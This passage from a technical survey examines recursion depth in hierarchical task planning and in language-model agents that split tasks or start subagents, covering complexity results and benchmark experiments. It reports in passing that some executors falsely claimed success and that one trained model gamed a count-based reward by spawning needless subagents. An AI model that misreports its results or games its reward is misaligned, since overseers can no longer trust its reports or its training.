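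Progression removes tasks once they are finished, so the repair job never has more than three tasks waiting, no matter how many repairs fail. The Hanoi planner has at most 19 tasks waiting while it produces the 1,023 moves for ten disks.

*Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* extends both tests from tasks without variables to methods with variables but no constants. It also gives an upper limit on the number of waiting tasks, though this does not limit the depth of the tree. With *k* initial tasks, at most *r* subtasks per method and *h* strata, the limit is *k* · *r*ʰ, or only *k* + *r* · *h* if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order. For the repair job this gives 1 + 3 · 2 = 7, while the true maximum is three.

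Alford and colleagues also examined five sets of methods that came with SHOP2, a well-known HTN planner, for logistics, stacking blocks, depots, robot navigation and the Towers of Hanoi. They found that all five were tail-recursive. Presumably SHOP2's Hanoi methods differ from the textbook ones above, or the researchers treated tasks with different parameters as different tasks. The logistics methods aren't recursive, and their mapping is "of depth 3", which probably means four tiers, since the numbering starts at 0. Five sets of methods distributed with one planner are limited evidence of how people write methods in general.

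A planner can search a finite space forever if it keeps returning to the same combination of state and task network. SHOP2 does not check whether it has already tried a combination, and the paper proposes adding that check.

### What recursion costs

HTN planning with unrestricted recursion is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can tell for every problem whether a solution exists. *Complexity results for HTN planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1996) proves this using context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with strings of symbols, much as methods replace tasks. The proof relies on the fact that no program can tell for every pair of such grammars whether some string can be produced by both.

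Tang and Bercher use a compact version of the proof. They start with two compound tasks and no order between them. One task spells a word from the first grammar using "on" actions, one for each letter, and the other spells a word from the second grammar using "off" actions. Preconditions require every "on" action to be followed immediately by the "off" action for the same letter. A solution therefore exists only if both tasks spell the same word, so a program that could always tell whether a solution exists could also solve the grammar problem.

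The proof needs recursion, so that the words can have any length, and it needs two tasks whose actions can interleave. Restricting either one can make planning decidable. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* gives exact results for methods without variables:

| Where recursion is allowed | Subtasks in a fixed order | Subtasks may be unordered |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| only through the last subtask | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
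| anywhere | EXPTIME | undecidable |

These classes describe how the worst case grows with the size of the problem. PSPACE problems need memory that grows polynomially. EXPTIME problems need at most exponential time, and NEXPTIME problems need exponential time even if the program can guess the right choices and only has to check them. EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. Variables generally make each decidable case exponentially harder, though the effect is often smaller if the methods contain no constants.

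If recursion is already limited to the last subtask, banning it entirely makes planning no easier in the middle column, because methods can still copy tasks by doubling. If *o₁* splits into two copies of an action, *o₂* into two copies of *o₁*, and so on, then *o₁₀* produces 1,024 actions. A problem with *p* facts has at most 2ᵖ states, so if it has a plan at all, it has one with fewer than 2ᵖ steps. Doubling *p* times produces enough steps for that plan, so ten or twenty methods without recursion can be as hard to plan with as a loop.

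Recursion allows repetition without a preset limit. Non-recursive methods fix the maximum number of repeats in advance, which is a serious restriction for a repair job.

*Regular* problems are a stricter class, in which each method has at most one compound subtask, and it comes after all the actions. The repair job is regular. Deciding whether a regular problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Tang and Bercher noticed that Erol and colleagues had used a broader definition, which also allows actions after the compound subtask, and found that both versions have the same complexity.

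A regular problem stays in PSPACE if it starts with several compound tasks, or if some methods put their compound subtask first while others put it last. Allowing both makes planning undecidable, even with only two compound tasks at the start. For tail-recursive problems, allowing one extra action after the recursive subtask is enough to make the class undecidable. A repair method with "write up the result" as that extra action isn't a problem in itself, but no program can handle every set of methods of that form.

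Planning can also be hard even when no tasks need splitting. Brand and colleagues considered networks that contain only actions, arranged in separate sequences that the planner has to interleave. Deciding whether any interleaving is executable is NP-complete, even with at most five kinds of action and four possible states. If the number of states is fixed and only a few ordered tasks can run side by side, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Depth is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because a shallow tree can be harder to plan than a deep one.

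### What recursive methods can express

We can compare planning methods by their complexity or by the plans they can produce. *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2014) treats each action as a letter and each executable plan as a word, so the set of all plans for a problem is a formal language.

Problems without recursion have finite languages. The repair job has infinitely many plans (repair, test, close; repair, test, repair, test, close; and so on), so no methods that fit the strict numbering can produce them all. Its language is *regular*, which means that a device with a fixed amount of memory can recognise it. Here the device only has to store the last step. Regular HTN problems are named after regular grammars, in which the recursive symbol always comes last.

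Recursion in the middle of a method can also match the steps before it with steps after it. Suppose a mechanic removes covers from a machine until she reaches the fault, repairs it, and then refits every cover. The task *open up* has two methods. One is to remove a cover, *open up*, and refit a cover. The other is to make the repair. Every plan contains equal numbers of removals and refittings, and no device with fixed memory can check this for every possible number of covers. The set of these plans is a *context-free* language. Höller and colleagues prove that HTN problems whose methods put all subtasks in a fixed order produce exactly the context-free languages.

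HTN problems with unordered subtasks can produce some languages that are not context-free, because actions from different branches can interleave. All the languages they produce are still context-sensitive.

### Adding actions outside the methods

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) shows that HTN planning can be made decidable without restricting recursion. It changes the definition of a solution so that the planner may insert actions that no method produced.

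A planner that can insert actions doesn't need deep recursion. If a compound task occurs below itself in the decomposition tree, we can cut out everything between the two occurrences and insert the lost actions directly. We can repeat this until no path contains the same compound task twice, so the depth is at most the number of compound tasks. The part of the plan that comes from methods then has at most *m*ᶜ actions, where *m* is the largest number of subtasks in a method and *c* is the number of compound tasks. Höller and colleagues use this bound to prove that the plans always form a regular language.

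The repair job has two compound tasks, so with insertion it never needs a depth of more than 2. After 20 failed tests, the plan contains 43 actions, which the original methods produce with a tree of depth 42. With insertion, a tree of depth 2 can produce the same plan. The tree generates one repair, one test and the closing of the ticket, and the other 40 actions are inserted. Someone who saw only the actions couldn't tell which tree produced them.

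### Planners with a depth bound

A planner can also limit depth directly, searching all the trees down to some depth and raising the limit if it finds no solution. Every solution has a tree of finite depth, and each limit allows only finitely many trees, so this search eventually finds a solution if one exists. If none exists, the planner may keep raising the limit forever, which is why HTN planning is called *semi-decidable*.

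A fixed depth bound guarantees that the search stops, but a failure then proves only that no solution exists within the bound. With the textbook methods and a bound of 9, a planner would report failure on the ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, although a solution exists at depth 10.

A 2009 program that translated HTN problems into PDDL, the usual input language for non-hierarchical planners, had a related difficulty. The user had to set an upper bound on recursion, and the translation was wrong if the bound was too low. Alford and colleagues later showed how to calculate a safe bound for tail-recursive problems. The bound was labeled a recursion depth in the program, but it limited the number of tasks waiting at once. The repair job needs room for only three waiting tasks, even though its tree can be arbitrarily deep.

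*Search Complexities for HTN Planning* (Alford, 2013) reports experiments in which translating even small or incomplete sets of methods for an ordinary planner greatly improved its performance.

### Methods written in advance

All these theorems assume a finite list of methods that someone wrote before planning began. This is a strong assumption, and the quality of the list matters. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, recount that the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, because badly written methods had made it produce plans that didn't solve the problems. Researchers then argued about whether giving a planner such detailed knowledge was cheating.

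An agent built on a language model usually has no such list, so nobody can check beforehand whether its tasks form a loop, and it may be unclear even afterwards. For example, an agent might split "fix the failing test" into subtasks that include "get the test to pass". The formal results assume we have already decided whether this is the same task again or a smaller one, as *tower(2)* is smaller than *tower(3)*.

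The numbering result does carry over to a finished tree, because each node is a separate event and none can lead back to itself. Each node's height is a valid number, so a tree of depth *d* needs *d* + 1 tiers. The payment tree needs six tiers, but would have needed four if the refund test had passed. The agent's owner would learn which number applied only after the run, unless a depth limit had ruled out the deeper tree from the start.

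## Experiments with decomposition on demand

A language-model agent has no fixed list of methods to inspect, so researchers have to run it to find out how deep its task trees grow. They have built several systems in which one controlling program, rather than a group of separate agents, prompts a model to split tasks while the work is under way. Some systems split a task after an attempt fails, others when the model rates it as too hard, and others when no single action would complete it. How to interpret a tree's depth depends on which trigger the system uses.

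### ADaPT: splitting after a failed attempt

As-needed decomposition in language-model agents goes back to *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023). Most agents at the time either chose one action at a time or wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. An agent with a fixed plan failed as soon as one step proved too hard. *ADaPT* splits only the steps that prove too hard.

It has an *executor*, a language model that acts in the environment one step at a time, up to a limit of 15 or 20 steps. It also has a *planner*, a language model that writes short plans, usually of three to five subtasks. An ordinary program, the *controller*, calls both of them. For each task it does the following:

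1. If the task is deeper than the depth limit allows, return failure.
2. Let the executor attempt the whole task. The executor ends with "task completed" or "task failed".
3. If it reports success, return success.
4. If it reports failure, have the planner split the task and join the subtasks with "and" or "or".
5. Go through the same steps for the subtasks and combine their results.

Subtasks joined by "and" must all succeed, in order. With "or", one success is enough, so the controller tries the next subtask only if the previous one failed.

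Prasad and colleagues use the example of putting a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the executor can manage the whole request, the tree is a single leaf at depth 0. If it fails, the planner splits the request into finding a mug *and* cleaning it *and* putting it on the desk, and the tree stays at depth 1 if the executor can do all three. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner splits that subtask into looking on the countertop *or* in the cabinet *or* in the drawer, and the tree reaches depth 2. Nobody can predict which tree will result without knowing where the mug is.

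Notation affects the depth too. The same plan fits on one line, as `(countertop or cabinet or drawer) and clean and put down`. ADaPT's controller allows only one connective per split, so it turns this line into two levels. A controller that accepted mixed expressions would record the same plan with a depth of 1.

Prasad and colleagues allowed up to three levels of tasks in two of their test environments, counting the original request as the first. They allowed four in the third environment because some tasks there involved recipes with more stages. Since the limit depended on the tasks, the use of three levels in the first two environments is weak grounds for labeling them strategic, tactical and operational.

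### ADaPT's results against other agents

The main tests used GPT-3.5 as both planner and executor in three environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, with 134 test games. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy something matching a customer's request. In TextCraft, which Prasad and colleagues built themselves, the agent crafts items from the game Minecraft, and some ingredients have to be crafted first.

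| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (the executor alone) | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan-and-Execute (one fixed plan) | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| ReAct with repeated attempts | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Reflexion (repeated attempts with written feedback) | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

The two methods with repeated attempts made about as many calls to the model as ADaPT did, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. The WebShop result is the least convincing, because it comes from a single run of 100 requests and a search-based method called LATS reached 38% in earlier work. A script that bought the first product in the search results got 24%, more than Plan-and-Execute did.

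Prasad and colleagues also varied the depth limit on smaller development sets. In all three environments, success rose when they allowed one split below the request, and rose again when they allowed two. They didn't test deeper limits, so these runs can't show whether deeper trees eventually reduce success.

In *ReCode*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of depth limits on a different system. Their model writes a short program in which unfinished functions stand for subtasks, then fills in each function until only basic actions remain. In a simulated science laboratory, with GPT-4o mini, scores were best at limits between about 6 and 12, peaking at 43.2% with a limit of 8. Yu and colleagues suspect that too much splitting fragments the decisions. Their limit of 8 isn't directly comparable to ADaPT's limit of 2, because ReCode splits tasks into single basic actions, while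 an undivided subtask in ADaPT can contain up to 20 steps.

### Does a weaker executor produce a deeper tree?

ADaPT decomposes a task only when the executor fails at it, so the same task can be a leaf for one executor and a planning node for another. The same request should therefore produce a deeper tree with a weak executor than with a strong one. If so, depth measures the gap between what the task requires and what the executor can do, and it doesn't show how strategic, or even how complicated, the task is.

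Prasad and colleagues tested how task difficulty affects decomposition by keeping the executor the same and making the task harder. In TextCraft, successful runs reached an average depth of 0.9 when the recipe had two stages and 1.8 when it had three. The executor alone succeeded at 26.9% of the two-stage recipes and 1.8% of the three-stage ones, and ADaPT raised these figures to 78.2% and 38.7%. The trees were shallower than the recipes, probably because the executor often crafted simple ingredients without a plan.

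For executors of different strength on the same tasks, the ADaPT paper gives success rates but no decomposition depths. The rates still allow a rough estimate of what share of ADaPT's successes needed decomposition. ADaPT first lets the executor attempt the whole request, so if ADaPT succeeds more often than the executor alone, the extra successes presumably needed at least one split. The last column below divides these extra successes by all of ADaPT's successes. GPT-3.5 was the planner in every row.

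| Executor, on ALFWorld development games | Alone | With ADaPT | Successes that needed a split (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shown only basic skills | 3.3% | 41.7% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 20.4% | 43.3% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, with its usual examples | 38.4% | 58.3% | 34% |

Splitting accounted for a larger share of successes when the executor was weaker, as the claim predicts. However, the estimate only separates trees of depth 0 from deeper ones. It also assumes that ADaPT's first attempt succeeds as often as the executor alone, which had three times as many steps.

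A later experiment suggests that this assumption can fail badly. Yu and colleagues re-ran ADaPT with newer models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ReAct solved 88.1% of the unseen ALFWorld games and ADaPT only 32.1%. Across all their tests, ReAct averaged 66.4 and ADaPT 33.4. This is strange, because such a strong executor should have finished most games on the first attempt and left little to split. Perhaps the executor had less suitable examples or too few steps, or reported success when it had failed. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival system and may not have tuned ADaPT as carefully as their own. Even so, ADaPT's 2023 lead may not carry over to current models.

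False reports of success also affect depth, because ADaPT stops splitting a task once the executor reports success. A weak executor that wrongly reports success therefore produces a shallow tree, just as a strong one does. Prasad and colleagues compared the executor's reports with the true results and found that the reported success rate was slightly too high on ALFWorld and TextCraft, and more than 30 points too high on WebShop. Depth reflects the gap between the task's difficulty and the executor's reported ability, which is a good measure of real ability only if the reports are accurate.

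A simple, direct test would be to give several executors the same tasks and planner, check success independently, and publish the depth of every decomposition tree.

### When splitting pays

Even without measured depths, there is a mathematical reason to expect stronger solvers to split less. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which the model splits problems before trying to solve them. Given a problem, the model either proposes subproblems or answers "This is a unit problem" and solves it directly. Some subproblems can use the answers to others. The model then merges the answers level by level.

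Let *u* be the probability of solving a problem directly, *d* the probability of splitting it correctly, *m* the probability of merging the answers correctly, and *s₁* to *sₙ* the probabilities of solving the *n* subproblems. Splitting succeeds with probability

*d* · *m* · *s₁* · … · *sₙ*.

None of these factors can exceed 1, so splitting can only beat a direct attempt if *d* · *m* > *u*. Suppose *d* and *m* are both 0.9, so *d* · *m* = 0.81. A solver with *u* = 0.9 should never split this problem. If a solver with *u* = 0.5 can split it into two subproblems and solve each with probability 0.8, splitting succeeds with probability 0.81 · 0.64 ≈ 0.52, slightly better than a direct attempt. The formula is only approximate for the actual system, because the system's model may correct mistakes in the subproblem solutions while merging them.

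Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3 70B on toy problems, such as taking one letter from each word in a list and joining the letters. Solving directly worked better on short lists, and splitting worked better on long ones. With general examples in the prompt, splitting became the better method somewhere between 10 and 20 words. With examples of the same kind of problem, this happened between 20 and 50 words, although the task wording and solving method also differed. This fits the idea that a better-prepared solver can solve larger problems without splitting them, but the evidence is thin because they used only one model.

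### ReCAP: planning ahead and splitting the first item

*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fixes the size of a leaf in advance, whereas in ADaPT a leaf is whatever the executor can manage. The model writes a full, ordered list of subtasks but deals only with the first item. If that item is an action the environment accepts, the program carries it out. Otherwise the model splits it into a new list and starts on the first item there. Once an item has succeeded or failed, the program shows the model the rest of the parent list again, and the model revises it before going on. Later items stay unsplit until their turn, and the model may have dropped them by then.

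ReCAP puts the parent list back in the model's context because agents often lose track of their larger plan during long tasks. In a cooking game called Robotouille, a ReAct agent was trying to cut an onion on a board that already held lettuce. It kept stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off. ReCAP went back to the larger plan, moved the lettuce to a table and cut the onion.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. Robotouille has an ordinary mode and a harder one with delays, in which the agent should do something else while food cooks. In FEVER, the agent judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in software projects.

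| Benchmark | Steps per task | ReCAP | ReAct | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4–25 | 91.0% | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Robotouille | 10–57 | 70.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| Robotouille with delays | 21–82 | 53.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| FEVER | 1–10 | 63.5% | 63.5% | not tested |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5–257 | 44.8% | 39.6% | not tested |

ADaPT's ALFWorld figure is the earlier GPT-3.5 result, whereas ReCAP and ReAct used GPT-4o, so that row isn't a fair comparison between ReCAP and ADaPT. ReCAP gained the most on Robotouille and nothing on FEVER, where tasks are short. On ALFWorld, ReCAP cost about three times as much as ReAct ($118 against $38 for all 134 games).

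Zhang and colleagues also measured the trees from 20 runs of one Robotouille recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato. The average depth was 3.4. Since each tree has a whole number of levels, the depth must have varied between runs. When they limited the number of levels, the success rate was 0% with two levels, 10% with three, 60% with four and 70% with five, compared with 80% without the added limit. The difference between 70% and 80% may well be chance, but the increase from three levels to four is large. Limiting this agent to three levels because driving has three tiers would have made it nearly useless for this recipe. Three levels might have been enough with another recipe or another model.

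The link between depth and ability is weaker in ReCAP because its leaves are single actions for every model. A strong model can't stop splitting earlier, even if it is good at larger tasks. It can save levels only by writing more of the actions directly into one list. In a comparison of five models on three recipes, ReCAP beat ReAct by 23 to 30 points, and the margin had no clear relation to the model's strength. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the depth of the trees in that comparison. The claim that weak executors produce deep trees is therefore best limited to designs like ADaPT, where an executor can take on a task of any size.

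### TaReD: levels that follow a hierarchy of tools

The levels of a recursive tree can mean something in themselves, even if depth varies with the executor or the run. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best example. Its agent splits tasks using a tool hierarchy that exists before any task arrives. Mao, Chen and colleagues tested it in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications with 457 tools for things like reading email and shopping.

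Codex, an AI coding agent, sorted the tools into 137 categories using only their public documentation. It didn't see the test tasks or their solutions. An ordinary program then built the hierarchy from these categories and checked that each tool appeared in it exactly once.

The number of levels can vary between branches because Codex was to add a level only where it separated useful groups. A path runs from a broad domain to a type of operation and then to a single tool, sometimes with a level in between for the application or the kind of object. For example, a checkout tool might come under cart operations, which come under commerce. This pattern puts a tool three or four steps below the root.

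During a task, the agent starts at the top of the hierarchy and reads short descriptions of the categories that seem relevant. When it has learned enough, it decides whether it can do the task directly. If it can't, it splits the task by category and handles each subtask the same way. It reads a tool's exact instructions only when it is about to use that tool.

With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld's hardest tasks, TaReD completed 69.3%, compared with 51.3% for ReAct, 46.7% for ADaPT and 29.3% for an agent with a fixed plan. Mao and colleagues then kept TaReD's recursion and changed only how the agent learned about tools:

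| How the agent learned about tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A list chosen before the task began | 51.3% |
| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| A list chosen beforehand, which the agent could extend | 58.7% |
| The hierarchy | 69.3% |

With preselected lists of tools, recursion did no better than ReAct. The rest of the gain came from the hierarchy. Part of it came from finding tools missing from the preselected list, whose absence seems to have blocked about 12% of the tasks. But the agent with the hierarchy also scored 10.6 points higher than an agent that could find missing tools by extending its list. This suggests that the grouping itself helped the agent divide its tasks, although all the runs used the same random seed.

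The levels of a tool hierarchy can have a stable meaning. "Cart operations", for example, refers to the same tools in every run, and anyone can look them up. But the task tree doesn't have to copy these levels. Mao and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a deadline in an email and add it to a to-do list. One split produces two subtasks that the agent can carry out directly, so the task tree has depth 1 even though the tools are deeper in their own hierarchy. A single leaf can also use several tools in a row. The model still determines when splitting stops, and a more capable model might stop sooner.

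The levels also don't correspond to Michon's tiers. They sort tools by function, and commerce isn't inherently strategic. Buying a pencil and buying a warehouse could use the same checkout tool at the same level. An owner could use the hierarchy to forbid an agent all purchases, but not to reserve the important ones for herself. Mao and colleagues also didn't test the same tools in a hierarchy with a fixed number of levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether three levels would have been enough.

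### Short tasks and harmless failures

Nearly all these tests took place in simulated worlds where a failed attempt does no lasting damage. ADaPT depends on this, because it splits a task only after an attempt at it fails and, unlike hierarchical task analysis, ignores how much harm the failure does. An agent that pays a supplier, wrongly reports failure and then splits the task may pay twice. A sensible designer would make the agent split such a task, or ask someone, before the first attempt. Its task trees would then be deeper where mistakes do more harm, even with an excellent executor.

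The tasks were also short. Mao and colleagues stopped each run after 100 steps or ten minutes, and Robotouille's longest recipe needs 82 steps. SWE-bench Verified comes closest to ordinary work, with real software and up to 257 steps, but each of its tasks is a single repair with tests that show whether it worked. A project that takes weeks seldom has such a test for every subtask, and its goals may change along the way. Without clear tests, an executor may stop too early because it thinks it has finished. Among the three ADaPT environments, this happened most often on WebShop, where success is the least clear-cut because a product can match a request partly.

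## Experiments with agents that start further agents

In ADaPT and ReCAP, one program calls the model, records the task tree and selects the next task. Other systems give the model a function that starts a *subagent*, which can call the same function. The model then shapes the tree by choosing when to delegate, usually within a depth limit. A few research groups have run the same tasks under several depth limits, which provides fairly direct evidence of how many levels an agent needs.

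### How one agent starts another

A parent agent writes a goal for a child agent in ordinary language, often with some data attached. The surrounding program starts a new copy of the agent, whose context holds little besides that goal. The child can do everything its parent can, including start children of its own. When the child finishes, it returns a result, and nothing else it read or wrote enters the parent's context.

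*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes agents starting further agents as a stack of *frames*. Starting a child adds a frame to the top, the model reads only the top frame, and the child's answer goes to the frame below. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines the process with markers for calls and returns. Under that definition, a run that never returns to the original request has no result. This would happen if an agent kept delegating, so designers have a good reason to set a depth limit.

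In the payment example, the agent with the whole request (R) could start a subagent with the goal "rewrite the payment code" (B). That subagent would not have the old contract's terms unless its parent passed them on. It could then start its own subagent for refunds, and the first agent might never receive a report of a failed test there.

Fixed manager-and-worker designs leave the agents much less choice. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses one, chain-of-agents, for comparison. In that design, workers read successive chunks of a document, each passing a summary to the next, and a final agent writes the answer. The designer decides in advance what each worker does, and no worker can start another.

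The tree of agents can be shallower than the task tree. One agent could make all six splits in the payment example within its own context, giving a task tree of depth 5 and a tree of agents of depth 0. The depths below count how many times one agent started another, so they are lower bounds on the depth of the task tree.

### Long documents with zero to three levels of subagents

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, used recursion to handle inputs too long for a model to read. Their program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and its opening words. The model then writes code to search and slice the text. This code can call a model on each slice, for example in a loop over a thousand documents. The program shortens whatever the code prints, so the model can't fill its context by printing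 the whole input.

With a depth limit of 0, the model can write code but can't call other models. With a limit of 1, its children are plain model calls that can't run code or start children. With a limit of 2 or more, the children get their own Python sessions and can start children of their own. In the main tests, GPT-5 handled the original request and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled all the calls below it.

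The four tasks require different amounts of work. CodeQA contains questions about the files in a software project, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a dataset and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to consider nearly every *pair* of entries, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

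| Depth limit | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

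On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the improvement came from storing the input outside the context, before any recursion. On OOLONG, most of it came from the first level of calls, and deeper levels added at most two points, equal to one task out of 50. OOLONG-Pairs was the exception, with a score that rose at every level. This is the paper's best evidence for deep recursion, but it comes from only 20 questions.

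A second model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse with subagents on some tasks. Its CodeQA score fell from 66.0 to 56.0 when Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 1, while its OOLONG score rose from 43.5 to 48.0.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It tested them on OOLONG and on S-NIAH, in which the model has to find one phrase in a large amount of unrelated text. According to Wang, the original paper left recursion beyond one level to future work, so the rows for limits 2 and 3 presumably come from a later revision.

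| Depth limit | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". The time measurements support this well. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question alone, 89.3 seconds with a recursion limit of 1, and 344.5 seconds with a limit of 2. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because each comes from a single run of 20 questions. The drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of only three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

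At least part of DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 with recursion came from better formatting. Wang checked the failed answers and found that the model had reached the right results but had written long explanations where the scoring program expected a short line.

Some of the failures at a limit of 2 were specific to recursion. When asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek once answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A subagent may have received the question without the text.

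Wang's OOLONG inputs had about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens (word fragments), while those in the original experiment had 131,000. Dividing the input helps less when a model can easily process all of it at once, which may explain why Kimi did best alone.

### Training all the agents in the tree

None of the models above had practised delegating, except for a small one that Zhang and colleagues trained separately. Gandhi and colleagues trained a single model to act as every agent in the tree. Their method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward. The reward of each agent is

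*R* = *s* + λ · (average *s* of its children),

where *s* is 1 if the agent completed its own task and 0 if it failed, with values in between for partial success. The constant λ sets the size of the bonus for successful delegation. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds with three of its four children successful gets 1 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 1.3. If it fails with the same children, it still gets 0.3.

For each original task, the model produces eight separate trees. The training program compares an agent's reward with the average reward of the agents at the top of the other seven trees, and strengthens the agent's behaviour if its reward is higher. Since there may be far more agents at the bottom of a tree than at the top, the program also gives every depth the same total weight. In a batch with 8 agents at depth 0, 24 at depth 1 and 96 at depth 2, this reduces the deepest agents' share of the influence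 on training from three quarters to a third.

The main test was TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game like the one used for ADaPT but with invented items, so that recipes can have any number of stages. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on recipes with 4 to 6 stages, with a depth limit of 6. They then raised the limit to 12 and tested the model on shorter and longer recipes. The single agent in the table is also Qwen3-4B, but trained without subagents.

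| Stages in recipe | Single agent | With subagents | Time, single agent | Time, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| 4–6 | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
| 7–9 | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |

The times cover only tasks that both solved. The agents with subagents took more steps in total, but many of them worked in parallel. Extra attempts don't explain the difference in success, since the single agent solved only 48% of the longest recipes when it had 25 tries at each.

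The agent was trained on shallow trees, but in testing its trees reached depths of up to 10, beyond the training limit. Their depth increased with the number of stages in the recipe. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned how much to delegate. However, the model had considerable help, because its instructions strongly recommended delegating intermediate ingredients and one of its tools reported how many stages an item still needed.

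Crafting also suits recursion unusually well, because each subtask is a smaller version of its parent, like *tower(n − 1)* in the Towers of Hanoi. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests have this structure, while real work often involves different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, debugging and checking.

The experiments also included two tasks closer to ordinary work. In one, Oolong-Real, the agent gathers facts from long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. With a depth limit of 2, a larger Qwen model scored 0.320 out of 1 with subagents and 0.203 alone. Nearly all the successful runs used only one level of subagents, because the agent could cut the transcript into chunks once and give each chunk to a subagent. The chain-of-agents design also scored 0.203, so using several agents did not by itself improve the score.

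DeepDive consists of questions that require a series of web searches, each depending on the answer to the last. With depth limited to 4, subagents raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 24% to 40% on 50 questions. The recursive agent reached an average maximum depth of 2.9 on questions that the single agent also solved, and 4 on those that only the recursive agent solved. Some of the runs that reached 4 might well have gone deeper without the limit.

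On questions that both agents answered, the agent with subagents took 14 times as long as the single agent on Oolong-Real and 18 times as long on DeepDive, where only 1.6% of the subagents ran in parallel. For searches of a user's inbox, where the agent only had to find one email, recursion made no lasting difference because the single agent caught up during training.

The size of a tree also depends on the training reward, so a large tree does not necessarily mean that the task is complex. In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful subagents instead of their success rate. The model learned to start many subagents for easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success on the actual task eventually fell.

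### Subagents with a full set of tools

At a depth limit of 1, the subagents in Recursive Language Models can only read and answer. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) give every subagent a full *harness*, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. Each subagent can plan, read and write files, run code, search the web and start further subagents. The default depth limit is 3.

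If a job involves one to five entries, the parent agent starts a child agent for each with an ordinary function call. For anything larger, it writes and runs a script that starts all the children in parallel, because providers cap the number of function calls a model can make in one turn. For a test document with 1,772 labelled entries, the parent can write a short loop that gives each entry to its own child, or it can put several entries in each child's goal to save money. The children write their results to a shared file, and the parent receives the combined output.

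Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. With GPT-5, it scored 81.4%, compared with 71.8% for the coding agent Codex and 64.4% for a recursive language model. Both comparison scores come from an earlier paper that also used GPT-5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 89.8%.

The gain over Codex is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that three levels are useful. Lumer and colleagues didn't vary the limit or report how deep the trees went, and one level of subagents could handle each entry separately. They also didn't measure cost with GPT-5. Their account of the runs is inconsistent, since they report in one place that the parent wrote a spawning script every time and in another that it sometimes answered directly, mostly on long inputs.

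### Solved subtasks and the right subtasks

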